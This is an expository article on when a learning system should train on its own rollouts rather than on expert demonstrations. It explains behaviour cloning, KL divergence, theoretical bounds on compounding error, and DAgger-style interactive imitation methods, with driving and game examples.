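# When a learner should trust its own rollouts over expert demonstrations

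## Demonstrations, rollouts and the choice between them

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train a computer system for tasks that take many decisions in a row, such as driving a car, playing a game or writing out a proof. In imitation learning, the system copies demonstrations, which are recorded examples of somebody competent doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts, called rollouts, which are scored, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Many systems learn in both ways, and their trainers have to decide how much weight to give each source, at what stage and for which part of the task. A learner "trusts" its own rollouts when its trainers let those rollouts, rather than the expert demonstrations, shape what it learns.

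### A learner at the wheel

Driving is an old test case. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. While a person drove, the network learned to match their current steering direction from a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. After about five minutes of training, it could steer the van alone at up to 20 miles per hour, even on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

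Pomerleau saw two problems with training ALVINN only on a person's driving. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the data would contain no examples of getting back there after straying. And a long straight stretch yields hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which teach the network to steer straight ahead and make it forget how to handle curves. So he used software to shift each picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and calculated the corrected steering for each shifted view. ALVINN therefore learned to recover from these calculated examples rather than from a driver's demonstrations.

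A language model writing a long solution to a mathematical problem is in a similar position. It can study worked solutions by people or by a stronger model. But when it writes alone, it has to continue from its own earlier lines, including any mistakes in them, and clean worked solutions don't contain such mistakes.

### Terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a learner or an expert picks an action in each state. It can be random, so π(a | s) denotes the probability of action a in state s. The *state* is everything the learner acts on at one step. For ALVINN, the state is one camera image and the action is a steering direction. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026). The model's next-token probabilities are its policy, and the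 probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each token becomes part of the next state, so a small change early on can alter everything after it.

A *rollout* is one attempt at a task by a policy, from start to finish, alternating between states and actions. The number of steps is the *horizon*, written T or H. Even a short task can have a long horizon. ALVINN could process 25 pictures a second, so ten minutes of driving comes to 15,000 decisions.

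*Reward* is a number for how well things went, given at every step or only at the end. The reward in *Sequence of Expert* (2025), a paper on driving planners, measures safety, progress and comfort at each step. For a mathematical solution, it is often 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect when a given policy acts from there on, so it depends on the policy. Suppose that completing a trip earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that the car has drifted half across the centre line. If a practised driver would complete the trip from there 95 times in 100 and the learner 40 times, the state's value is 0.95 under the driver's policy and 0.40 under the learner's.

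An *expert*, or teacher, is whoever or whatever the learner may copy or consult. It can be a person at the controls, a scripted program or another trained policy, as Santana notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). The term describes a role more than a level of skill. In *SAFER* (2026), Qu, Huang and colleagues used an agent trained by reinforcement learning as the expert in one of their two driving simulators. A *demonstration* is a recorded rollout of the expert.

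Data are *on-policy* if they come from the learner's current policy and *off-policy* if they come from any other source, including the learner's own earlier policies. Text that a model generated earlier in training was on-policy at the time, but Song and Zheng point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) that it goes stale as the model changes. The distinction between offline and online learning is a separate one, which depends on whether the learner works from a fixed data set or keeps gathering new data.

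### How far apart two policies are

Training often needs a measure of how far the learner's policy lies from the expert's, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

This is the average log ratio over samples from p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. In an exercise by Santana, the true probability that a robot faces an obstacle is 0.7, but a model of its surroundings puts it at 0.5. The divergence is 0.082 with samples from the true distribution and 0.087 with samples from the model, so the direction hardly matters for distributions this close.

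The choice between demonstrations and rollouts matters a good deal when either the expert or the learner regularly does something the other almost never does. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. The expert passes it on the left or the right equally often, while the learner passes it on the left 99 times in 100.

- Forward KL, with the expert supplying the samples: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61
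- Reverse KL, with the learner supplying them: 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Forward KL is high because many of the expert's samples are right-hand passes, which the learner has almost stopped making. Reverse KL is lower because nearly everything the learner does is something the expert also does. If the expert instead goes left 99 times in 100 and the learner picks each side half the time, the two values swap. Reverse KL is then higher because the expert hardly ever makes half of the choices the learner makes.

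If the learner's model can represent the expert's policy, theorists call the expert *realizable*, and both divergences can reach zero. Otherwise, the direction of the divergence determines how the learner's copy differs from the expert. Song and Zheng illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Forward KL stretches the curve over both humps and puts extra weight on the gap between them, whereas reverse KL settles near one hump. If the two humps represent a car steering left or right of a van, the gap represents steering into the van.

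### Cloning, fine-tuning and reinforcement

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to use demonstrations. The trainer splits them into pairs, each containing a state and the expert's action in that state, and adjusts the learner's parameters to reduce the average mismatch between its actions and the expert's. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the mismatch can be the squared difference between the two angles. For a choice among a few manoeuvres, training raises the probability that the learner assigns to the expert's choice. This produces a policy without using rewards or requiring the learner to drive during training.

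*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. It trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that the model tends to write answers of the same kind. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss to be minimised as the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the expert's answer. The loss is large when the model gives the expert's answer a low probability. Since the expert supplies the samples, SFT in effect lowers the forward KL divergence on the expert's texts.

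*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs starting points and a reward but no model answers. The current policy produces rollouts, the reward function scores them, and training shifts probability towards the actions in rollouts that scored well. Training maximises the average reward r(x, y) when the learner itself produces y. The resulting policy doesn't necessarily resemble any expert's. Jiang and colleagues formally write SFT as a special case of RL in which only the demonstration itself, word for word, earns a reward, and the reward is larger the less probable the demonstration was under the model.

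An imitation loss averages over the states in the expert's record, but driving performance depends on the total reward over the states that the learner's own driving leads to, as the formulas in *Sequence of Expert* show. The difference between these two sets of states is called *distribution shift*, and it can make small errors compound over a long horizon.

### States, advice and judgement

Choosing between demonstrations and rollouts involves three choices that a trainer can make separately: whose states the learner trains on, who says what to do in them, and who judges the result. Zhao and colleagues make part of this distinction when they separate where learning takes place from how supervision attaches to it. Judgement is a separate choice because a mark for a finished attempt carries different information from advice at each step, and the two often come from different parties. A *verifier*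 is anything that supplies such a mark: a test suite, an answer key, a person, or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts people's ratings.

A learner can trust its own rollouts for one purpose and an expert for others, as in a driving lesson. The pupil is at the wheel, so the pupil's own driving, including wobbles and late braking, determines which situations arise. The instructor says at each moment how to steer and decides at the end whether the drive was good enough. A learning system in the pupil's position would trust its own rollouts to show which situations it will face, but would rely entirely on the expert for how to drive and how well the trip went.

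The common training methods combine the choices differently. In DAgger, for example, the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text, which is scored using a teacher model's probabilities.

| Method | Whose states? | Who says what to do there? | Who judges the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, SFT | the expert's | the expert | nobody, unless a filter discards bad demonstrations |
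| DAgger | mostly the learner's | the expert | nobody; agreement with the expert stands in for success |
| On-policy distillation | the learner's | the teacher model | nobody; agreement with the teacher stands in for success |
| Reinforcement learning | the learner's | nobody | a verifier |

Experiments can easily change both whose text the student learns on and which of the teacher's mistakes reach it. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, compares on-policy distillation with a form of SFT that keeps only the teacher's correct solutions. SFT trains the student on the teacher's text and distillation trains it on its own, but the answer key also removes the teacher's failures from SFT and not from distillation. If one method wins, whose text the student learned on may not be the only reason.

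The states can also come from agents other than the expert and the learner. Qu and colleagues let half-trained agents drive badly in simulation, added scripted disturbances, and let the mistakes play out. Their expert then labelled every state along the way with the action it would have taken and the value it assigned. The simulator also recorded collisions, which provided a signal that didn't depend on the expert.

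### What speaks for each source

Demonstrations are safe, since the learner doesn't have to crash to learn from them, and informative, since every step shows a competent action. They can also contain moves that the learner would never have found on its own. Sometimes demonstrations are enough. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy cloned from about 3.3 hours of autopilot driving in the CARLA simulator drove for hours without a collision. It sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, although its data contained no recoveries. Earlier attempts in the same project with reinforcement learning had failed to produce reliable driving. However, the car was alone on the road and the project has left systematic evaluation to future work, so the result should be treated only as encouraging.

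Demonstrations are fixed. They cover only what the expert happened to meet, and an expert who never errs cannot show how to recover from an error. Rollouts contain exactly the states the learner reaches, including its mistakes, and it can generate new ones whenever its policy changes. But many of them may be bad, and a bad rollout on a public road can end in an accident. Qu and colleagues add that the learner sees only the outcome of a collision, not what it should have done instead. Other rollouts have no score, since an essay, unlike a sum, has no answer key. Rollouts can also be repetitive. A policy that never overtakes can drive a thousand miles without producing an example of overtaking, much as ALVINN's human driver could produce a mile of straight road.

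*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from rollouts and learning from demonstrations to two ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. You get feedback on your own play, but only once per game, and it doesn't identify the losing move. Learning from a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice will rarely reach.

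*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the boldest case for learning from experience. It argues that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but is unlikely to surpass them on its own. It also argues that the human data able to improve a strong system are running out, and that experience will "ultimately dwarf" human data in scale. Its main example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

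Silver and Sutton extend their argument to human judgement. If an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the learner cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what the action brought about. People can still provide these, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, rather than by approving the recipe. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

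Silver and Sutton would stop relying on the expert for states, advice and judgement. AlphaProof is good evidence for this in formal mathematics, where a machine can check every proof. But the system learned from human proofs first, and the example does not show how far it would have got without them. The other proposals in their essay have less reliable checks. A health assistant that learns from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep gets a grounded reward, but those numbers can improve while the user's health does not.

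## Deciding whether copying the demonstrations is enough

A trainer who has demonstrations can clone them before running any rollouts. Whether to go further depends on how much the learner's small errors hurt its performance once it acts alone. Theoretical estimates of this harm range from an amount independent of the task's length to one that grows exponentially with it. The range reflects different assumptions about the expert, the actions and the data.

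### How one mistake turns into many

Suppose a learner has been trained to copy a driver. In situations from the driver's own trips, its action differs from the driver's in one decision out of a thousand, an error rate of ε = 0.001. A trip takes T = 200 decisions, and each decision can add a loss of at most 1. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the learner would make Tε = 0.2 mistakes per trip on average.

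A driving error changes the next image the learner sees. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives the example of a video game driver trained to copy demonstrations. After a small error, the car is no longer in the middle of the road, and the screen looks unlike most of the training images. This makes the learner more likely to err again and move closer to the edge, where it has seen almost no examples, and it often ends up driving off the road.

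Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on this. Their bound follows from a short argument, at least when the expert always does the same thing in the same state:

1. Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, it meets only states that the expert would also have met. The error rate ε, measured on the expert's states, therefore applies.
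2. The chance of a departure somewhere in the trip is at most the sum of the error rates at the T steps, which is Tε.
3. After a departure, nothing is known about the learner's behaviour. At worst, it pays 1 at every step, or T in total.

Writing J for expected total cost, π for the learner's policy and π* for the expert's, this gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε · T = J(π*) + T²ε.

In the example, the chance of a trip with no mistakes is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, if errors are equally likely at every step. Yet the bound on the extra cost is 200² × 0.001 = 40, a fifth of the worst possible total. Doubling the trip's length would quadruple the bound to 160. Beyond 1,000 steps, the bound is useless because it exceeds the worst possible total.

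The bound of 40 is pessimistic for a learner that usually makes no mistake, if errors are spread evenly over the trip. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) work through this case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that is lost from then on spends T − t + 1 steps lost. Over all 200 steps, the expected number of lost steps is 18.8, a little under half the bound.

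The full 40 is possible if the errors come early. ε is an average over the trip, so the whole allowance of 0.2 could fall on the first step. The learner then turns the wrong way out of the drive on one trip in five and is lost for all 200 steps, giving an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 = 40. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of this kind from the earlier paper, in which the learner's expected cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. A learner has this expected cost if it matches the expert with probability 1 − εT and otherwise incurs the maximum cost, T. So nobody can prove a tighter general bound from ε and T alone. Ross and colleagues prove a tighter one, but it also requires a low error rate on the learner's own states and an expert who could recover from any mistake made there with little added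 cost.

Errors also compound when a model writes a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. Ross and colleagues give a formula, due to Kääriäinen, for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence of yes-or-no outputs where a slip reverses every later output until a second slip reverses them back. With T = 200 outputs and a slip probability of ε = 0.001 at each one, the formula gives about 17.7 mistakes, compared with 0.2 for a model that always receives the correct previous output.

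### What more demonstrations can buy

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given, but a trainer controls the number of demonstrations and has to know what error rate to expect from them. Ross and Bagnell's example proves that a policy with error rate ε can do badly, but cloning would not produce that policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, on this example, cloning from a single demonstration reproduces the expert's performance exactly.

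They therefore asked how well any algorithm can do with N demonstrations. They studied tabular problems, which have a finite set of states S and in which learning what to do in one state reveals nothing about another. When the expert is deterministic, cloning loses at most about |S|T²/N compared with the expert, where |S| is the number of states. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all such problems.

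The lower bound arises because the learner has to guess in states that no demonstration reached, where it has no information about the expert's action or where its own actions would lead. The bound holds even if the learner can act for N episodes and query the expert in each state it visits, so DAgger has no advantage over cloning in the worst case.

It helps if the learner has an exact model of how each action changes the state, such as a perfect simulator. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the expert on the states in the data and, on the rest, tries to match the expert's distribution over states. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) bounds the same algorithm's loss by a multiple of |S|T^(3/2)/N. For 200 steps, replacing T² with T^(3/2) lowers the bound by a factor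 of about 14, ignoring constants.

### Counting whole demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a much more favourable result for cloning. They directly bounded how far the learner departs from the expert over a whole trajectory, instead of adding up errors step by step. They assumed that the expert is realizable and that the total reward for a trajectory lies between 0 and a fixed number R, however many steps it takes.

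The limit on a learner's average loss need not depend on the horizon, as a simple example shows. Suppose the learner chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert is deterministic. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point on more than 1 per cent of trips, the chance that it agrees with 2,000 complete demonstrations is below 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them agrees with all the demonstrations is under 0.2 per cent. A learner that picks a policy consistent with every demonstration will therefore almost certainly match the expert from start to finish on at least 99 trips in 100. It can lose no more than R on each remaining trip, so its average loss is at most 1 per cent of R, whatever the number of steps in a trip.

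Logarithmic loss, the average of −log π(a | s) that supervised fine-tuning also uses, extends the argument to stochastic policies. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on the learner. Minimising logarithmic loss therefore finds the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, which is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories.

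Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over trajectories, P, and the learner's, Q:

D²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(τ) − √Q(τ) )²,

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. The distance is zero if the two distributions are equal. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, its square is of the order of log|Π| / n.

The remaining step is to turn this distance into lost reward. The loss is at most R times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. For a deterministic expert, the total variation distance is at most a constant times D². For a stochastic expert, who may act differently in the same state, it is at most a constant times D itself, which is a weaker limit when D is small. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action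 Quantization*, restate the resulting bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step. In terms of R, and leaving out constants, they are:

- for a deterministic expert, R · log|Π| / n
- for a stochastic expert, R · √( log|Π| / n )

With a million candidate policies, log|Π| is about 13.8. To get within 1 per cent of R, the learner would need on the order of 1,400 demonstrations from a deterministic expert or 140,000 from a stochastic one. Neither figure changes if the trip takes 20,000 steps instead of 20.

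This works only if log|Π| does not grow with the horizon. A neural network normally applies the same parameters at every step, so a longer task does not give it more parameters to learn. But with |S| states and |A| possible actions, a table with a separate entry for every state at every step can represent |A|^(|S|T) policies, so log|Π| is |S|T · log|A|. If each step can also earn a reward of 1, then R = T, and the bound for a deterministic expert becomes |S|T² · log|A| / n. Apart from the logarithm, this is the quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues proved unavoidable in tabular problems. One factor of T comes from the size of the total reward and the other from learning each step separately.

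The T²ε bound also still holds. A policy that makes a mistake once in a thousand decisions can still lose 40 in the driving example. But we can't tell from the bound how small ε will become when every step of a long demonstration helps train the same parameters.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions alone, letting the learner act and consult the expert cannot improve the guarantee in general. Suppose a confusing junction turns up on one trip in n. The chance that n demonstrations all miss it is about 37 per cent. The learner then has to guess, and it can lose the whole reward, R, if it guesses wrong. Driving n practice trips itself doesn't help, because the junction is no more common on those trips and the learner can't ask about a junction it hasn't met. In both cases the expected loss is of the order of R/n. The expert's advice on the learner's own states is worth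 more than extra demonstrations only if the task has some further property, such as letting the learner recover from mistakes with little loss of reward.

Their experiments fit the theory. They cloned experts in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, varying the length of the task and the number of demonstrations. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between learner and expert did not grow as the task became longer. The Walker2d result is more surprising because the robot's actions are continuous, and the theory is weakest for continuous actions.

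### When actions are continuous

A learner almost never reproduces a real-valued action, such as a steering angle, exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how this undermines the guarantees above. In its example, a learner uses n noiseless samples to estimate a function whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner's typical error can fall to about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of an exact match is zero. If any difference counts as a mistake, then ε = 1 however many samples there are, and the T²ε bound is useless. The Hellinger distance has the same defect, since it treats two deterministic policies that steer at 3.00 and 3.01 degrees as completely different.

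Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors in copying an expert can do harm even in a forgiving system. In the systems they studied, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Yet for any learning method that returns a smooth policy, with or without random noise of a fixed kind, there are problems in which the error during a rollout of T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, until it reaches a ceiling. For 200 steps, that factor is around 17,000.

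Their proof relies on two worlds the learner cannot tell apart, because the demonstrations contain no sideways deviations. Suppose the learner copies the demonstrated actions and corrects any sideways deviation x by adding a · x. For one choice of the paper's parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a in one world and by −0.9 + a in the other. To shrink the deviation, a must be below −0.4 in the first world and above −0.1 in the second, so no value works in both. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the deviation grows by 15 per cent per step in either world, reaching about a thousand times its original size after 50 steps. An expert who knows which world it is in can remove the deviation in one step, with a = −1.4 in the first or a = 0.9 in the second.

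More demonstrations reduce the initial deviation but not its rate of growth. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but then the learner would not be imitating the expert. The result applies to every method that uses only the fixed data, even one that knows the rewards. If the system may be unstable without intervention, the factor can be as high as 2^T, and no kind of policy avoids it in general.

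In stable systems, a learner that knows how the system responds can avoid the problem by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's states are spread out in every direction, the penalty for plain cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon. Pomerleau gave ALVINN this kind of variety by shifting camera images sideways.

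Another option is to divide the range of each action into bins, so that the learner chooses among a finite number of actions and exact matches become possible again. Cao and Xie show that the effect of the resulting rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, meaning that nearly identical states lead to nearly identical probabilities over the bins. Errors can still compound exponentially if the policy meets only the weaker condition that similar states lead to similar actions. More demonstrations do not remove the rounding error.

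The form of the policy matters too. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several forms on a simulated system built to be hard for cloning. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloned networks. Action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without taking new observations in between, improved the results further. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settles down by itself. The size of these differences is a poor guide to ordinary robots, since the system was built to be hard.

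Robotics researchers use action chunking almost everywhere. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) investigated why it works by training policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time, based on what the camera had shown several steps earlier, did as well as chunking or better. This counts against the common explanation that chunks shorten the effective horizon by reducing the number of separate decisions. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the view ten steps before, which suggests that people react with a delay.

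In other settings, chunking still outperformed a fixed delay. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to how a chunked policy combines predictions made at several delays, much as a group of separately trained models would. They matched chunking's performance in all their simulated and real-world tests by choosing the delay at random. A trainer whose cloned robot fails may therefore be able to fix it by changing what the policy predicts, without collecting new data.

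### Signs that cloning is failing

In a real system, it is hard to check whether the expert is realizable or the demonstrations are varied enough, but trainers can look for signs that copying is not enough. In Bagnell's driving game, a simple linear model learned to predict a player's steering from the screen accurately enough for the job. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training recordings, so it had not merely memorised them. Yet the car failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of further recordings brought it close to the nearly faultless laps of a learner trained with DAgger.

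Low held-out loss combined with poor rollouts is the easiest symptom of compounding error to spot. Held-out loss doesn't measure how the policy performs in states that only the learner reaches. In one training run by Simchowitz and colleagues, validation loss fell while the learner's rollouts got worse, so choosing the version with the lowest validation loss would have meant picking one of the worst policies. It is therefore worth running at least a few rollouts, in simulation if necessary, before choosing between versions. If held-out loss is high, compounding error may not be the main problem, and a better model or more data is the natural thing to try.

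A second test is to train on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations and compare how often the rollouts succeed. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, doubling the number of demonstrations from a deterministic expert halves the bound on the loss. If held-out loss keeps falling but the rollouts do not improve, the new demonstrations probably cover the same states as the old ones. Demonstrations that start from awkward positions may still help, because they show the expert recovering.

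The timing of errors can also help show whether the learner recovers from its mistakes. In the example with 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, trips with at least one mistake would average 1.1 mistakes if errors were independent. If the learner never found its way back, it would spend an average of 104 steps off course on such trips. To count mistakes after the first one, the trainer needs to know what the expert would have done in the learner's states, or needs a rough substitute such as the distance from the centre of the lane.

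Errors may cluster in one part of a task because that part is harder. A trainer can check this in a simulator by starting the learner from the expert's state at, say, step 150 and comparing how it drives from there with how it drives from its own state at the same step. If it drives well from the expert's state and badly from its own, distribution shift is the likelier cause, and more recordings of faultless driving will not contain the examples it needs.

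## Letting the learner act while the expert labels

A cloned policy that fails in states its own mistakes led to needs examples of what to do in those states. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects these examples by letting the learner act and asking the expert what action it would have taken in the states the learner reached. Later methods mostly change who is in control at a given moment and how often the expert has to answer.

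### One round of DAgger

DAgger repeats a cycle of acting, labelling and retraining. If πᵢ is the learner's policy in round i, the round goes as follows:

1. At every step of a rollout, a weighted coin toss decides who acts. The expert picks the action with probability βᵢ and the learner with probability 1 − βᵢ.
2. The trainer records every state that these rollouts reach.
3. The expert labels each state with the action it would take there, whoever was in control at the time.
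4. The trainer adds the labelled states to a single data set that also holds those from all earlier rounds.
5. Supervised learning on the whole data set produces the next policy, πᵢ₊₁.

After the last round, the trainer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

The mixing weight β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary cloning. It can then drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by halving each round. Early learners make many mistakes and reach states that a better learner will never visit, so letting the expert take some of the actions keeps the rollouts in more useful states. But the expert has to give up control eventually, or the data won't show where the learner goes by itself. DAgger's guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds to tend to zero.

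Pooling the data stops the learner from swapping one fault for another. Suppose one learner drifts to the left, and its successor, trained on the expert's corrections, drifts to the right. If the trainer discarded the old data, the third learner would train only on right-hand drifts and might go back to drifting left. With pooled data, each new policy is trained to match the expert in all the situations earlier learners ran into.

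The theory also relies on pooling. Let ℓᵢ(π) be policy π's average disagreement with the expert on the states from round i. A training method is called "no-regret" if, over many rounds, the policies it picks do about as well on average as the best single policy chosen with hindsight. The remaining gap, γ, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows. Always picking the policy that best fits all past data has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. When the learner does all the acting, it follows that

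min ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) + γ.

The first step holds because the lowest of N numbers cannot exceed their average, and the second is the no-regret property. Since ℓᵢ(πᵢ) measures πᵢ's errors on the states πᵢ itself reached, at least one of the N policies has a low error rate on the states it reaches.

This argument has two weak points in practice. First, the loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Second, the right-hand side is small only if a single policy can match the expert on the states visited by all N learners, including the worst of them. A model large enough to copy the expert on the expert's own states may be too small to match it on all of these.

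### What one wrong action costs

A low error rate doesn't guarantee good performance, because some errors do far more harm than others. Ross and colleagues define u as the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. When u is small, the expert can recover from any single wrong action with little added cost.

To see how u enters the bound, imagine that the learner drives the first k steps of a trip and the expert drives the rest. Now let the learner drive one step more. The two trips differ only in who acts at step k + 1, so the expected cost rises by at most u times the chance that the learner errs there. Extending the learner's share one step at a time, from none of the trip to all of it, gives

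J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where J is again the expected total cost, but ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states.

On the earlier trip of T = 200 decisions with an error rate of ε = 0.001, the added cost is at most 0.2 if u = 1, as with a small wobble that the expert would correct at the next step. If the expert needs five costly steps to get back into the lane, u = 5 and the bound is 1. If a mistake can put the car in a ditch at the start of the trip, u = 200 and the bound is 40, the same as the T²ε bound for cloning. The expert's labels on the learner's states are of little use if even the expert can't get out of the ditch.

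The guarantee for DAgger adds a constant to this bound and requires many rounds. With unlimited rollouts per round, the number of rounds grows roughly as uT, which is 1,000 for u = 5 and T = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, it grows roughly as u²T², or a million. The original experiments needed far fewer rounds.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. As in Bagnell's driving game, a linear model predicted a person's steering from the screen, and more laps by that person did not improve cloning, because most of the laps were very similar. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. An earlier method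 called SMILe, which chose at random among the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

The second test was Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a stage about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of being right up against one. When the cloned player sometimes ended up in that position, it stayed stuck. The players trained with DAgger got stuck too, but in later rounds they learned to get free because the expert had labelled those positions.

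This test also compared schedules for β. The player covered an average of 3,030 units per stage when the expert's share of the actions halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. The difference is about 1 per cent of a stage, so it is weak evidence for halving. Ross and colleagues suggest that the learner, left alone, filled its early data with pictures of Mario stuck in one place, whereas an occasional expert action freed him. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round made learning clearly slower, and performance was still rising after 20 rounds.

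DAgger helped less in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter. Each prediction used the previously predicted letter as an input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5 per cent. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, so there was little distribution shift to correct.

More recent work also suggests that interaction isn't always worth the effort. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full knowledge of future events that the learner lacked. When the expert had to allow for uncertainty or used a simplified forecast, cloning from a fixed set of demonstrations already generalised well.

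### Deciding who is in control

The planning program in Super Mario could label 5,000 states per round, but a person can't do this for long. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore measure how demanding training is by the number of states the expert has to label, which in plain DAgger is every state.

People also label badly when they don't have full control of the car. If the learner has full control, the person turns a steering wheel that does nothing. If control switches at random between the two, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a learner trained on such labels may pick up behaviour quite unlike the person's normal driving.

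Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses a second model, called a safety policy, to reduce the number of expert queries. The safety policy predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If so, the expert drives, and the expert labels only these states. The trainer updates both models after each round so that the safety policy reflects the learner's current weaknesses. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger used fewer queries than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash.

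In HG-DAgger, a person watches the learner drive and takes over when they judge the situation unsafe. The person then has sole control until the car is back in a safe position, and the system records labels only during these recoveries. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In about a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. Over a similar distance, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's policy had no road departures or collisions. Kelly and colleagues consider these numbers too small to be conclusive. In their simulator, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control, and they suspect that the human labels had deteriorated.

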